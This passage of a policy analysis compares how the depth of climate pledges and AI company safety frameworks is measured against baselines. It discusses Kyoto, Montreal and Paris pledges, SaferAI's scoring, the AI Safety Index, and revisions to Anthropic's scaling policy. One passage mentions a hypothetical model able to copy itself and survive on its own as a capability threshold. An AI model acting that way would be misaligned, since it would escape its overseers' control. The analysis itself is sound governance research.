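The third kind, a projection with current policies, works the same way but has a recent cut-off date, so it includes any laws the government has passed since making the pledge. The forecaster has to decide whether to count a law that has no budget yet, and whether officials will enforce it.

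Finally, some governments promise to reduce emissions per unit of economic output, or emissions intensity. The emissions such a pledge allows depend on growth:

allowed emissions = promised intensity × economic output

Suppose a government promises to cut emissions intensity, or emissions per unit of output, by 40 percent in ten years. If the economy grows by 5 percent a year, output will be 1.63 times as large, and the country may emit 0.6 × 1.63, or 98 percent of what it emits now. If growth is 2 percent, it may emit only 73 percent. Because the limit rises with output, the government doesn't have to restrain an unexpected boom to meet it. But intensity usually falls without any climate policy, as machines improve and services replace heavy industry. In 2002 the Bush administration promised to cut American intensity by 18 percent in ten years, but it forecast a 14 percent fall even without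 the new initiative. For the same output, the pledge allowed 82 tonnes of emissions for every 86 in the forecast, or about 5 percent less.

| Baseline | Economic growth | Technology | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in a past year | No forecast | No forecast | Only what laws had achieved by that year |
| Projection without new policy | Forecast, often the government's own | Forecast of how fast equipment improves | Laws in force at the cut-off date, sometimes fewer |
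| Projection with current policies | Forecast, usually more recent | Forecast using recent prices | Laws adopted so far, if the forecaster expects them to work |
| Emissions per unit of output in a past year | The allowance rises with output | No improvement | Only what laws had achieved by that year |

### How a high baseline makes a pledge look deep

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises that in fifteen years it will emit 30 percent less than business as usual. Its energy ministry expects emissions to grow by 4 percent a year, to 180 million tonnes, so the pledge allows 126 million tonnes. Two independent teams expect slower growth.

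| Forecaster | Yearly growth in emissions | Baseline | Pledge allows | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy ministry | 4% | 180 | 126 | 54, or 30% |
| First independent team | about 1.8% | 130 | 126 | 4, or 3% |
| Second independent team | about 1.2% | 120 | 126 | −6, so zero |

If the second team is right, the country could abandon a few of its existing measures, emit 5 percent more than it otherwise would have, and still announce that it had kept its promise. The general formula is:

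real cut = 1 − (1 − promised cut) × claimed baseline ÷ true baseline

A government can promise a 30 percent cut in emissions without changing anything if it overstates its baseline by 43 percent. For a 50 percent cut, it has to claim double the true baseline. In general, the real cut is zero when the claimed baseline is 1 ÷ (1 − promised cut) times the true one. Small errors in annual growth can add up to an overstatement this large. In the table, overstating annual growth by 2.2 percentage points turns a promised 30 percent cut into a real cut of 3 percent.

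A ministry may produce a high forecast in good faith, because it believes the government's own growth plans or because it prepared its numbers before solar panels became cheap. Analysts can check the forecast against past growth and against the forecast that the same government uses for its budget.

In its first pledge under the 2015 Paris Agreement, Turkey promised to emit up to 21 percent less than business as usual in 2030. Its baseline for that year was 1,175 million tonnes, so the pledge allowed 929 million, at a time when the country was emitting less than 500 million. In 2022 Turkey emitted about 560 million tonnes, less than half the 2030 baseline. That year it raised the promised cut to 41 percent below the same baseline, which allows about 695 million tonnes. The new pledge is much deeper, but it still requires Turkey to emit less than it otherwise would only if its emissions would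 have grown by more than about 2.7 percent a year between 2022 and 2030.

### Russia and Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol

A baseline taken from a past year can be inflated, just like one taken from a forecast. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on what developed countries could emit from 2008 to 2012. Its legal form was firm by the criteria of Abbott and colleagues, because the limits were exact and the compliance committee had an enforcement branch. Crossen (2003) explains in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* that governments wanted a credible compliance system because they were taking on binding limits.

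Most of the Kyoto Protocol's limits used 1990 as the baseline. Russia and Ukraine promised that their average emissions over a five-year period would not exceed their 1990 level. But the Soviet economy had collapsed after 1990, and by 1997 Russia's emissions had fallen by more than a third and Ukraine's by about half. Russia would have had to increase its emissions by more than half in little over a decade to reach its limit. Over the five years, it received allowances for 16.6 billion tonnes and had between 5 and 6 billion left over. Ukraine received 4.6 billion and used less than half.

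The depth was zero for these two countries, but their surplus could also weaken other countries' promises. The protocol let governments trade allowances, each of which permitted the buyer to emit another tonne. In 2009 Japan bought 30 million allowances from Ukraine. If Japan would otherwise have cut its emissions by 30 million tonnes to meet its own limit, the sale reduced the agreement's depth by that amount, since Ukraine did not have to make any cuts in return. Some buyers asked sellers to spend the money on reducing emissions, which could make up for part of the loss.

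Traders called the surplus "hot air". Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) calculated that the 36 countries that took full part in the first period emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit, and that hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of this. All 36 complied. Only nine exceeded their own limits, and they covered the difference with units from elsewhere.

Negotiators had reasons to tolerate Russia's shallow commitment. The protocol could enter into force only if the developed countries that ratified it accounted for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. By mid-2003, according to Crossen, 110 parties had ratified, but they accounted for only 43.9 percent. The United States was against ratification, so the other parties' commitments could not become law without Russia. This veto helps to explain why they never reopened Russia's limit, and why in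 2001 they nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for managing its forests. It does not explain the limit itself, which dates from 1997, before the United States pulled out.

For the second period, from 2013 to 2020, governments added a rule that cancelled any allowances above a country's average emissions in 2008 to 2010. This in effect replaced the 1990 baseline with a more recent one. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected to the rule, and Russia took no limit for the second period.

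### The Montreal Protocol: two very different baselines

Estimates of the Montreal Protocol's effect range from almost nothing to saving the ozone layer. The original 1987 text required rich countries to cut their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s.

Downs and colleagues still considered the protocol shallow, based on two papers from 1994. The economist Scott Barrett compared it with what countries would have done if each had pursued only its own interests, and concluded that it may not have increased the world's net benefits substantially. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the protocol formalized cuts that polluters "were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". A country can rationally cut CFCs on its own if it expects the savings from fewer skin cancers to exceed the cost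 of substitutes.

Downs and colleagues add that most of the cuts came before ratification, but those cuts may still be a result of the treaty, because a company that expects a ban has good reason to move early. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The American ban on CFCs in most spray cans is a better example for the sceptics, because it dates from 1978, nine years before the protocol was signed, and so was too early to be a response to it.

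Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) later simulated the "world avoided", in which nobody had ever regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, ozone fell 17 percent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 percent below it by 2065.

The simulation does not test Barrett, Murdoch and Sandler's claim. Its baseline leaves out all regulation, including laws that countries had passed by themselves, and assumes 3 percent growth, whereas the economists argue that producers and governments would have acted differently. The simulation is good evidence of how much damage unrestrained use would have caused. That damage is a reason to think that governments would eventually have acted without a treaty, though perhaps late and not all of them.

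The two sides were also judging different commitments. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996, and created a fund to pay for substitutes in poorer ones. China and India joined only after governments had agreed on the fund, which suggests that they were not planning to give up CFCs on their own. Later emissions give some limited evidence of the baseline. Monitoring stations found that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 rose again after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Evidently, some manufacturers still preferred CFC-11 decades after the treaty if they expected to avoid detection.

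The 1987 promise was probably shallow for the United States, which had already acted and stood to gain from acting further, but the later promises were probably deep for countries where the refrigerator market was just starting to grow quickly.

### Paris pledges against current policies

Under the Paris Agreement, each government writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and chooses its own baseline. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's UN climate summit in Turkey. To compare the pledges, analysts calculate how many tonnes of emissions each would allow in its target year and subtract that from the emissions projected under current policies.

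Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate action, adds a rule for slack targets in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). If a target would allow more emissions than current policies are likely to produce, the project uses the current-policies level instead. This counts negative depth as zero. Without the rule, one country's target of 20 million tonnes below its expected emissions would be cancelled out by another country's target of 20 million tonnes above its own.

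Measured against current policies, the pledges add little. Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) puts the figures at 2.8°C and 2.6°C. The near-term pledges therefore have a depth of 0.1 or 0.2°C. They look larger when measured from a past year. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts the same pledges at a cut of 11 to 15 percent from 2025 levels by 2035, but that includes any fall that current policies would bring about anyway.

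Longer-term promises look deeper. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.1°C of warming when binding long-term targets are included and 1.9°C when every announced net-zero target is included, up to 0.8°C below its projection for current policies. The project warns that long-term targets may be empty without policies behind them, though they would still count as deep promises even if governments broke them.

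Estimates of this kind also change for reasons unrelated to pledges. UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept their pledges and up to 2.8°C with current policies, a depth of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. A year later the depth had shrunk to 0.2 degrees. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions, while the year's new pledges had a negligible effect. Changes in method had accounted for a tenth of a degree of the previous year's improvement. Climate Action Tracker likewise raised its current-policies figure by 0.1 degrees, mostly because of new data. Revisions are thus about as large as the depth these analysts are trying to measure, so a change of a tenth of a degree from one year to the next is very weak evidence of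 whether governments have promised more.

The numbers are more useful for single countries. UNEP's 2019 report found that six G20 members would meet their main targets with the policies they already had: China, the European Union, India, Mexico, Russia and Turkey. India, Russia and Turkey would emit at least 15 percent less than their targets allowed. Roelfsema, van Soest and colleagues (2020) compared policies and pledges for 2030 across several models and found that full delivery of the pledges would close about a third of the gap between current policies and a path consistent with the Paris goals. That reduction would come from the countries whose targets required more than their existing policies would achieve.

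The 2025 round was similar. The new G20 pledges would bring emissions in 2035 to 2.8 billion tonnes a year below their level under current policies, according to GreenTech Lead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. That reduction is about 6 percent of the roughly 44 billion tonnes the G20 now emits each year. Some members again set targets weaker than their existing policies.

Brazil and the United States contributed most to the 2.8 billion tonnes. The American share shows that a pledge can become deeper against this baseline when a country weakens its climate policies. After the United States repealed some of its policies, forecasters raised their projection of its emissions by about a billion tonnes, which made its unchanged target deeper by the same amount. The United States had promised nothing new and had become much less likely to keep its pledge. It left the agreement in January 2026.

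A country can be off track only if its target requires more than its policies deliver, so deep targets often have poor prospects of being met. Japan Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”* lists nine G20 members as off track, or uncertain, to meet their targets with existing policies. Climate reports treat this as a failure, which is right as a forecast of compliance but not as a measure of depth.

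### Laws passed because a pledge was coming

The European Union was on UNEP's 2019 list with Russia and Turkey, but for a different reason. Russia and Turkey had set targets above their likely emissions. The EU had agreed in 2014 to cut its emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and had then spent several years passing laws to do it. By 2019 those laws were part of current policies, so the pledge required little beyond them. Comparing a pledge with current policies therefore does not distinguish an undemanding pledge from one that a government has already acted on.

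The same thing can happen before a pledge exists. Suppose a government is on course to emit 100 million tonnes in ten years. It expects to promise 80 million at next year's summit and passes a coal tax now to prepare. By the time it makes the promise, a projection based on current policies already shows 80 million, so the pledge's depth is zero. If the analyst sets the baseline's cut-off date before the tax, the depth is 20 million. The right choice depends on whether the government would have passed the tax without the summit, which can't be determined from an emissions model. A government that wanted a higher score could also delay the tax until after the summit.

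The draft text of the 2026 summit shows how much the cut-off date matters. UNFCCC credits the world with "significant collective progress", from more than 4°C of expected warming in some projections before the Paris Agreement to around 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their national plans. The pledges appear to reduce expected warming by at least 1.4°C when measured from the old projections, but they reduce it by 0.2°C when measured from UNEP's current-policies projection.

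Measured against the old projections, the agreement's estimated effect includes changes that may have had other causes. According to Renewable Matter, renewable generating capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected since 2015, and solar power seven times as fast. Cheaper panels would have replaced some coal without any agreement. The new projection errs in the other direction because its baseline includes every law already on the books, even those that governments passed to keep their pledges. The true figure probably lies between 0.2 and 1.4 degrees, and analysts can report both ends of that range.

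Evaluations after the fact can narrow the range a little. UNEP's 2026 report reviewed more than 220 studies of climate policies, and EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports that emissions under the electricity policies studied averaged 9 percent below an estimated baseline without them. Such studies help separate the effect of a law from the effect of cheap solar panels, but they don't show whether parliament passed the law because of a pledge. Finding that out requires looking at who proposed the law, what ministers said it was for, and whether similar countries without a pledge passed one too.

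### Early action

A country that cuts emissions early can make its later pledges look less ambitious, because depth is measured against the emissions expected without a pledge. Suppose two towns, Elm and Oak, each emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2010. Elm insulated its houses and was down to 70,000 by 2020, while Oak did nothing and still emitted 100,000. Both expect no further change without a pledge. If both now pledge to reach 65,000 tonnes by 2030, Elm's pledge has a depth of 5,000 tonnes and Oak's has a depth of 35,000.

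Oak's promise does require seven times as much change from now on, but that doesn't mean Oak has done more for the climate or that Elm should have waited. The United States faced a similar problem to Elm's under the Montreal Protocol. It had already taken CFCs out of most spray cans, the easiest use to give up, so cutting 50 percent from 1986 levels meant starting on refrigerators and foam.

Analysts usually supplement the depth of the newest pledge with a second number, either the change since an early year that all parties share or the level each party has reached, such as emissions per person. But an early base year rewards a fall in emissions caused by economic collapse as generously as one caused by policy, as Russia's allowances show. The Kyoto rule that cancelled surplus allowances had the opposite fault, because it would have taken allowances from countries that had worked to reduce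 their emissions as well as from those whose factories had closed.

### Judging pledges by a temperature goal or by fairness

Because baselines are so uncertain, many analysts prefer to ask whether pledges are enough, which measures adequacy rather than depth. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports a UN estimate from October 2026 that the latest pledges would cut global emissions by 6 percent by 2035, while limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of roughly 60 percent from 2019 levels. This comparison does not use a projection of what governments would have done otherwise.

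But the benchmark can change too. UNEP used to measure pledges against a scenario in which warming hardly exceeded 1.5°C. In 2026 it concluded that this was no longer possible and adopted a scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces part of UNEP's summary, gives the effect on the 2035 gap, the difference between emissions if pledges are fully delivered and emissions under the benchmark.

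| Benchmark for 2035 | Gap, in billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Old 1.5°C scenario, with cuts starting in 2020 | 25 |
| New 1.5°C scenario, with cuts starting in 2025 | 16 |
| Below 2°C | 6 |

The gap to 1.5°C is 9 billion tonnes smaller under the new scenario because that scenario allows for the world's failure to cut emissions for five years. UNEP acknowledges this and points out that emissions must now fall by 5.7 percent a year, compared with 5.0 percent under the earlier benchmark. But anyone who compared only the size of the gap in the two reports would think that governments had promised much more.

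A temperature goal also applies to the whole world, so it cannot by itself show whether one country's pledge is enough. Analysts also need a principle for dividing the remaining emissions among countries. Suppose a rich country with 10 million people emits 80 million tonnes, a poorer one with 30 million people emits 60 million, and together they may emit only 100 million. If each person gets an equal share, the rich country must cut its emissions to 25 million tonnes and the poorer one may increase its emissions to 75 million. If both cut by the same percentage, they may emit about 57 and 43 million. Other principles allot more to countries that have emitted little in the past, or require larger cuts from those that can afford them. Climate Action Tracker draws on published studies that use different principles, so that its ratings do not rest on a single view of justice.

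A pledge can be fair or adequate and still be shallow. If the poorer country would have emitted 70 million tonnes anyway, its promise to stay below 72 million is fair by the equal-shares rule but has no depth.

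## What existing scores of AI safety frameworks measure

An analyst can measure the depth of a climate pledge by subtracting the pledged emissions from the emissions projected without the pledge. AI safety frameworks contain few numbers, and outsiders have no projection of what a company would do without its framework. People who score the frameworks therefore rely heavily on the text.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed an early scoring method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, when only a few companies had published a framework. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. One criterion covers how credible it is that a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, which measures adequacy. The criteria on transparency and outside scrutiny are closer to measuring form. Another criterion covers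 whether the company could feasibly keep its commitments. Promises that require large changes are usually harder to keep, so greater depth could lower a framework's grade on this criterion. Alaga and colleagues suggested using the rubric in surveys, expert panels and audits, and left the grading to others.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

The scores by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI are much more detailed. For the version of March 2026, they read more than 100 pages of frameworks from twelve companies and applied 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

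- risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks they could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which test results should trigger a response;
- risk treatment: what safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work;
- risk governance: who makes the decisions, and who can challenge them.

A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 percent if it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Hedged wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Stelling and colleagues explain that one purpose of a framework is to settle practices early enough for staff, regulators and the public to examine them before a danger appears. They also give some credit for outside audits, which can hold a company to account even if its public promises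 are loose.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The scores are also out of date for some companies. Anthropic's score covers version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, because version 3 came out after the assessment closed. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

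### What the 65 criteria measure

Some of the criteria measure form, some measure content, and many measure both. The table gives six examples. The number of points each is worth, out of 100, is the product of the weights that Stelling and colleagues publish.

| Criterion | What it mainly measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds for risk, such as test scores | Precision | 2.2 |
| External auditors | Monitoring, part of Raustiala's structure | 2.5 |
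| A policy to halt development until safeguards are sufficient | How firmly the company commits itself, and to what | 3.3 |
| Coverage of the main risks in the research literature | Content | 5.0 |
| An executive risk officer | Content | 0.8 |
| Reasons to think the safeguards keep risk below the accepted level | The company's own case for adequacy | 3.3 |

Stringency does affect some scores. Anthropic loosened its security standard on insiders one week before releasing a model that needed that standard. Stelling and colleagues say that this change, and the company's failure to justify it, kept Anthropic from scoring higher. They also criticize clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let a company judge its safeguards by what its competitors do. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had already developed the same dangerous capability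 without equivalent protection.

No criterion measures depth, which would require a baseline for each company. Research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models would help, and SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, did use them. Stelling and colleagues dropped them because a paper may describe something a company did only once, and because large companies publish more than small ones. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which experts attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. Anthropic does not promise to do this in its framework, so the framework gets no credit for it. That is reasonable for a study of commitments, but Anthropic's 2022 description is the kind of evidence that would help establish a baseline.

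### A promise can be present without being good

Stelling and colleagues also say that they can assess whether a framework describes the processes on their list, but not whether those processes are well designed. A company could meet the criteria with processes that are badly calibrated, too permissive or ineffective. For example, it could score well for defining capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or score well for promising outside audits but hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. To detect such problems, the scorers would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

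One criterion, for example, covers how often a company tests its models. For full marks, a framework has to set a schedule based on both time and growth in the computing power used for training, and give clear reasons for it. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for promising "regular" tests. Naver scored 90 percent for promising to test every three months, or whenever performance increased sixfold. Anthropic scored 100 percent with a six-month interval, although its calendar schedule required half as many tests as Naver's. Companies earn marks for stating an interval and defending it, but the checklist sets no standard for how short the interval should be.

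Suppose a company called Fir promises to run its full set of tests at least every six months and whenever its training compute has grown fourfold, and explains why. It already tests every month because its engineers want the results, and would do so without the promise. Another company, Hazel, writes that it hopes to test regularly, which it expects to mean about every two months. Without its framework, Hazel would test once a year.

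| | Fir | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| Form: likely score on SaferAI's criterion | 100% | 25% or less |
| Stringency: scheduled tests a year | 2 | 6 |
| Depth: additional tests a year | 0 | 5 |

Fir could cancel ten of its twelve yearly tests and still keep its promise. Hazel would have to run six times as many tests as it otherwise would.

### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculate what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best provision on every subject from the twelve frameworks. They take the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combine these scores using the usual weights. The result, which they call the peer ceiling, is 51 percent, almost three times the median. (Their abstract gives 54.)

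The ceiling is higher than any single company's score because no company scores highest on every criterion. For example, two equally weighted criteria cover oversight, one about a board committee and the other about a body outside the board.

| | Board committee | Outside body | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Peer ceiling | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

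The gap between the median and the ceiling is much wider in risk governance (20 and 75 percent) than in risk analysis and evaluation (17 and 28 percent). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banking or aviation but mostly have not, whereas nobody may yet know how to set good risk thresholds for AI.

This is useful evidence that companies could write better frameworks, but weaker evidence that they could easily be safer. A company with a score of 18 could reach 51 by copying other companies' paragraphs. The copied text would not make the company safer if it already did what the text describes, and otherwise the company might never do it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that closing the gap would make AI safer only if better frameworks are associated with lower risk.

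They also found that 24 of the 65 top scores went to companies other than the five they consider leaders in capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The leaders may have something to learn from the others, but companies with less advanced models may also find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to carry it out. G42 came third overall with 24 percent and had the only dedicated management-level risk committee. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses, which helps explain why the text covers much of what SaferAI looks for.

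### When a company changes the text

A score of a framework's text can track revisions, since anyone can compare two versions. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. It released its model Grok 4 in July and published a final framework without those thresholds in August. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above the draft's thresholds.

The draft had also committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The final version dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that the company "may" notify law enforcement. Stelling and colleagues marked xAI down for both changes.

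The missing thresholds matter more for depth than the scores reflect. Two equally exact thresholds score the same for precision, even if a current model has already crossed one and the other is years out of reach. The two criteria on defining risk thresholds, one for descriptions and one for numbers, are together worth about 4.4 points out of 100, regardless of what the thresholds would have required.

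Google DeepMind's 2025 revision shows that a less precise commitment is not necessarily less strict. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had referred to a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates". This could be stricter or laxer, depending on which years the company has in mind, but it is clearly harder for an outsider to check. The revision also weakened the framework's content by allowing the company to consider how much risk its model would add to what competitors had already created.

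Anthropic's version 3 dropped the pledge to pause on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main argument for the change was that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do. A promise to pause alone could be very deep, since a company in a race would be unlikely to stop otherwise. But the criterion on halting development is worth only 3.3 points, and Anthropic had scored 50 percent on it, so removing the promise could lose it at most half of those points. Anthropic also added sections on risk reports and external review, which earn points under other criteria, so a framework could lose its deepest promise and still end up with a higher score.

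### Why Meta came out ahead of Google DeepMind

Meta scored 21 percent in the SaferAI study and Google DeepMind scored 20. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta scored 5. The Future of Life Institute's index also places Google DeepMind above Meta.

Stelling and colleagues say they score only explicit commitments, while the other scorecards also include evidence such as safety research and reports on new models. Meta's framework describes specific ways someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe, and it scored 41 percent for this kind of risk modelling, compared with 13 percent for Google DeepMind's. Meta's also says more about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework hedges more. One clause, for example, says that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary".

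A one-point gap is too small to support much of a conclusion. The criterion on publishing risk models is worth 4 points, so lowering Meta's score on it by a single step, from 50 percent to 25, would remove the gap. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about such steps. The comparison does show that a company can write a relatively explicit framework while doing less well on research and reporting. None of the three scorecards measures whether either framework changed its company's behaviour.

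### The AI Safety Index

The summer 2026 edition of the index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts each graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

| Area | Main evidence |
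|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Conduct: tests the company has actually run |
| Current harms | Results and conduct: safety benchmarks, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | Text, using SaferAI's four groups of criteria |
| Existential safety | Published strategy, research and internal controls |
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and track record |
| Information sharing | Disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying |

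The frameworks make up only a sixth of the overall grade. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but the index's own panel does the grading. Five companies appear in both SaferAI's results and the index, but the two sets of results are not exactly comparable because the index used evidence up to June 2026.

| Company | SaferAI, March 2026 | Index: frameworks | Index: overall |
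|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Two assessments graded different versions of the same company's framework, one giving it a B minus and the other 34 percent. The B minus sounds far better, although both scales are presented as absolute. Unlike a count of tonnes, neither scale has a natural zero or maximum.

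Even the grade for frameworks depends on more than their text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, but each received a D minus, which the Future of Life Institute says largely reflects Chinese regulation. Mistral, which has not published a framework either, received an F.

The reviewers' comments are sometimes more informative than the grades. For example, they criticize xAI for having no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This is a problem of form, which precise numbers would not fix.

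The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and it urges Anthropic to restore its pledge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies had backed away from commitments to release new systems only with safety measures that matched the systems' capabilities. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both the winter 2025 edition, before it dropped its pledge, and the summer 2026 edition. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the change, but readers cannot tell because the index has no separate grade for what the promises require.

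Including conduct brings the index closer to measuring what a company does, though the institute cannot verify most of what companies report and has to assume it is true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. But the index gives a company that tests its models thoroughly the same credit whether or not a promise made it run the tests. The index's evidence about a company's conduct before it made its promise is more useful for estimating depth, because that conduct could serve as a baseline.

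## Whether AI safety frameworks go beyond what developers already do

A company's earlier conduct is only one possible baseline for judging its safety framework, and using it can overstate or understate the framework's effect. Without the framework, the company might have improved its safeguards anyway, or it might have let them weaken under pressure from rivals.

### Four baselines

The easiest baseline to document is what the developer was already doing when it published the framework. The evidence comes from documents with known dates, such as reports on earlier models, test records and previous versions of the framework. Outsiders can often find out which tests a company ran, but seldom how well it protected its model weights.

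Comparing a company's practice with that of other developers shows whether it is ahead of its field. This requires the same kind of evidence from those developers, and it needs care because companies copy one another. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since built similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. If they did so because of Anthropic's policy, comparing Anthropic with them understates what the policy achieved.

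A third baseline is what competition would have led the company to do. Estimating this requires internal evidence, such as release schedules, budgets and staff testimony. Companies that faced similar pressure without a framework can also serve as a comparison.

Finally, commercial interest or the law may already require some of what developers commit to in their safety frameworks. The evidence for this is in customers' contracts, insurers' terms, statutes and the lawsuits a developer is likely to face. For example, a developer that guards its model weights is also protecting its most valuable product from theft.

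Suppose a developer called Larch promises to test every new model for 20 days before release, which is what it already does.

| Baseline | Days of testing | Depth of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's practice when it published the text | 20 | 0 |
| Its peers' practice | 10 | 10 |
| What competition alone would lead it to do | 5 | 15 |
| The least its customers and the law would accept | 12 | 8 |

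The best estimate of what Larch would do without the promise combines the last two rows. Rivals would push it towards 5 days of testing, but customers would not accept fewer than 12, so the promise to test for 20 adds 8 days. If its rivals were far behind, Larch might have tested for 20 days anyway, and the promise would add nothing. A critic who calls the promise empty and a defender who calls it twice the industry norm may therefore agree on the facts but compare the promise with different baselines.

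### Four kinds of clause

Depth also varies within a framework, because its clauses relate to existing practice in different ways. The examples below come from Anthropic's policy and the notes Anthropic published with it.

| What the clause does | Example | What its depth depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Records existing practice | A 2024 list of planned security controls, many of them already in place | A description alone requires nothing |
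| Forbids backsliding | A promise to keep or strengthen current protections against misuse | How likely the protections were to weaken |
| Requires new conduct now | Regular reports on the risks of its models, introduced in February 2026 | What the company would have published anyway |
| Binds only past a future threshold | A promise to delay a very capable model if the company is clearly in the lead | How likely the threshold is, and what the company would do on reaching it |

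A commitment that first requires a developer to do something new can later serve mainly to preserve what it already does. In February 2026, Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months required something new. Once the company publishes these reports routinely, the promise will mainly keep it from stopping.

Describing a safeguard can also commit a developer to maintaining it. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic must keep its practice in line with the safeguards it describes in a risk report, or else track and report noteworthy changes. This is a mild rule against backsliding, since the company may weaken a safeguard if it reports the change.

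### The original promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Existing models needed ASL-2. A model that could help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons would need ASL-3, which required stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left higher levels largely undefined, hoping to work them out as models improved.

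These were if-then commitments, with a pause as the last resort. In a later version with the same design, Anthropic allowed itself to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the danger threshold or the ASL-3 safeguards were already in place.

Compared with what the company already did in 2023, these clauses required little more than testing, since no model had reached the thresholds. They could become much deeper commitments once a model did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or security strict enough to have a similar effect. Company leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

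Anthropic changed several triggers before it gave up the pause. In October 2024 it decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to further tests and faster preparation, but no longer automatically to stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models that needed the level below. Another change made the policy stricter. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was safely below a threshold, so doubt alone could trigger the safeguards. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 on that basis, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

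### The promise to "maintain or improve"

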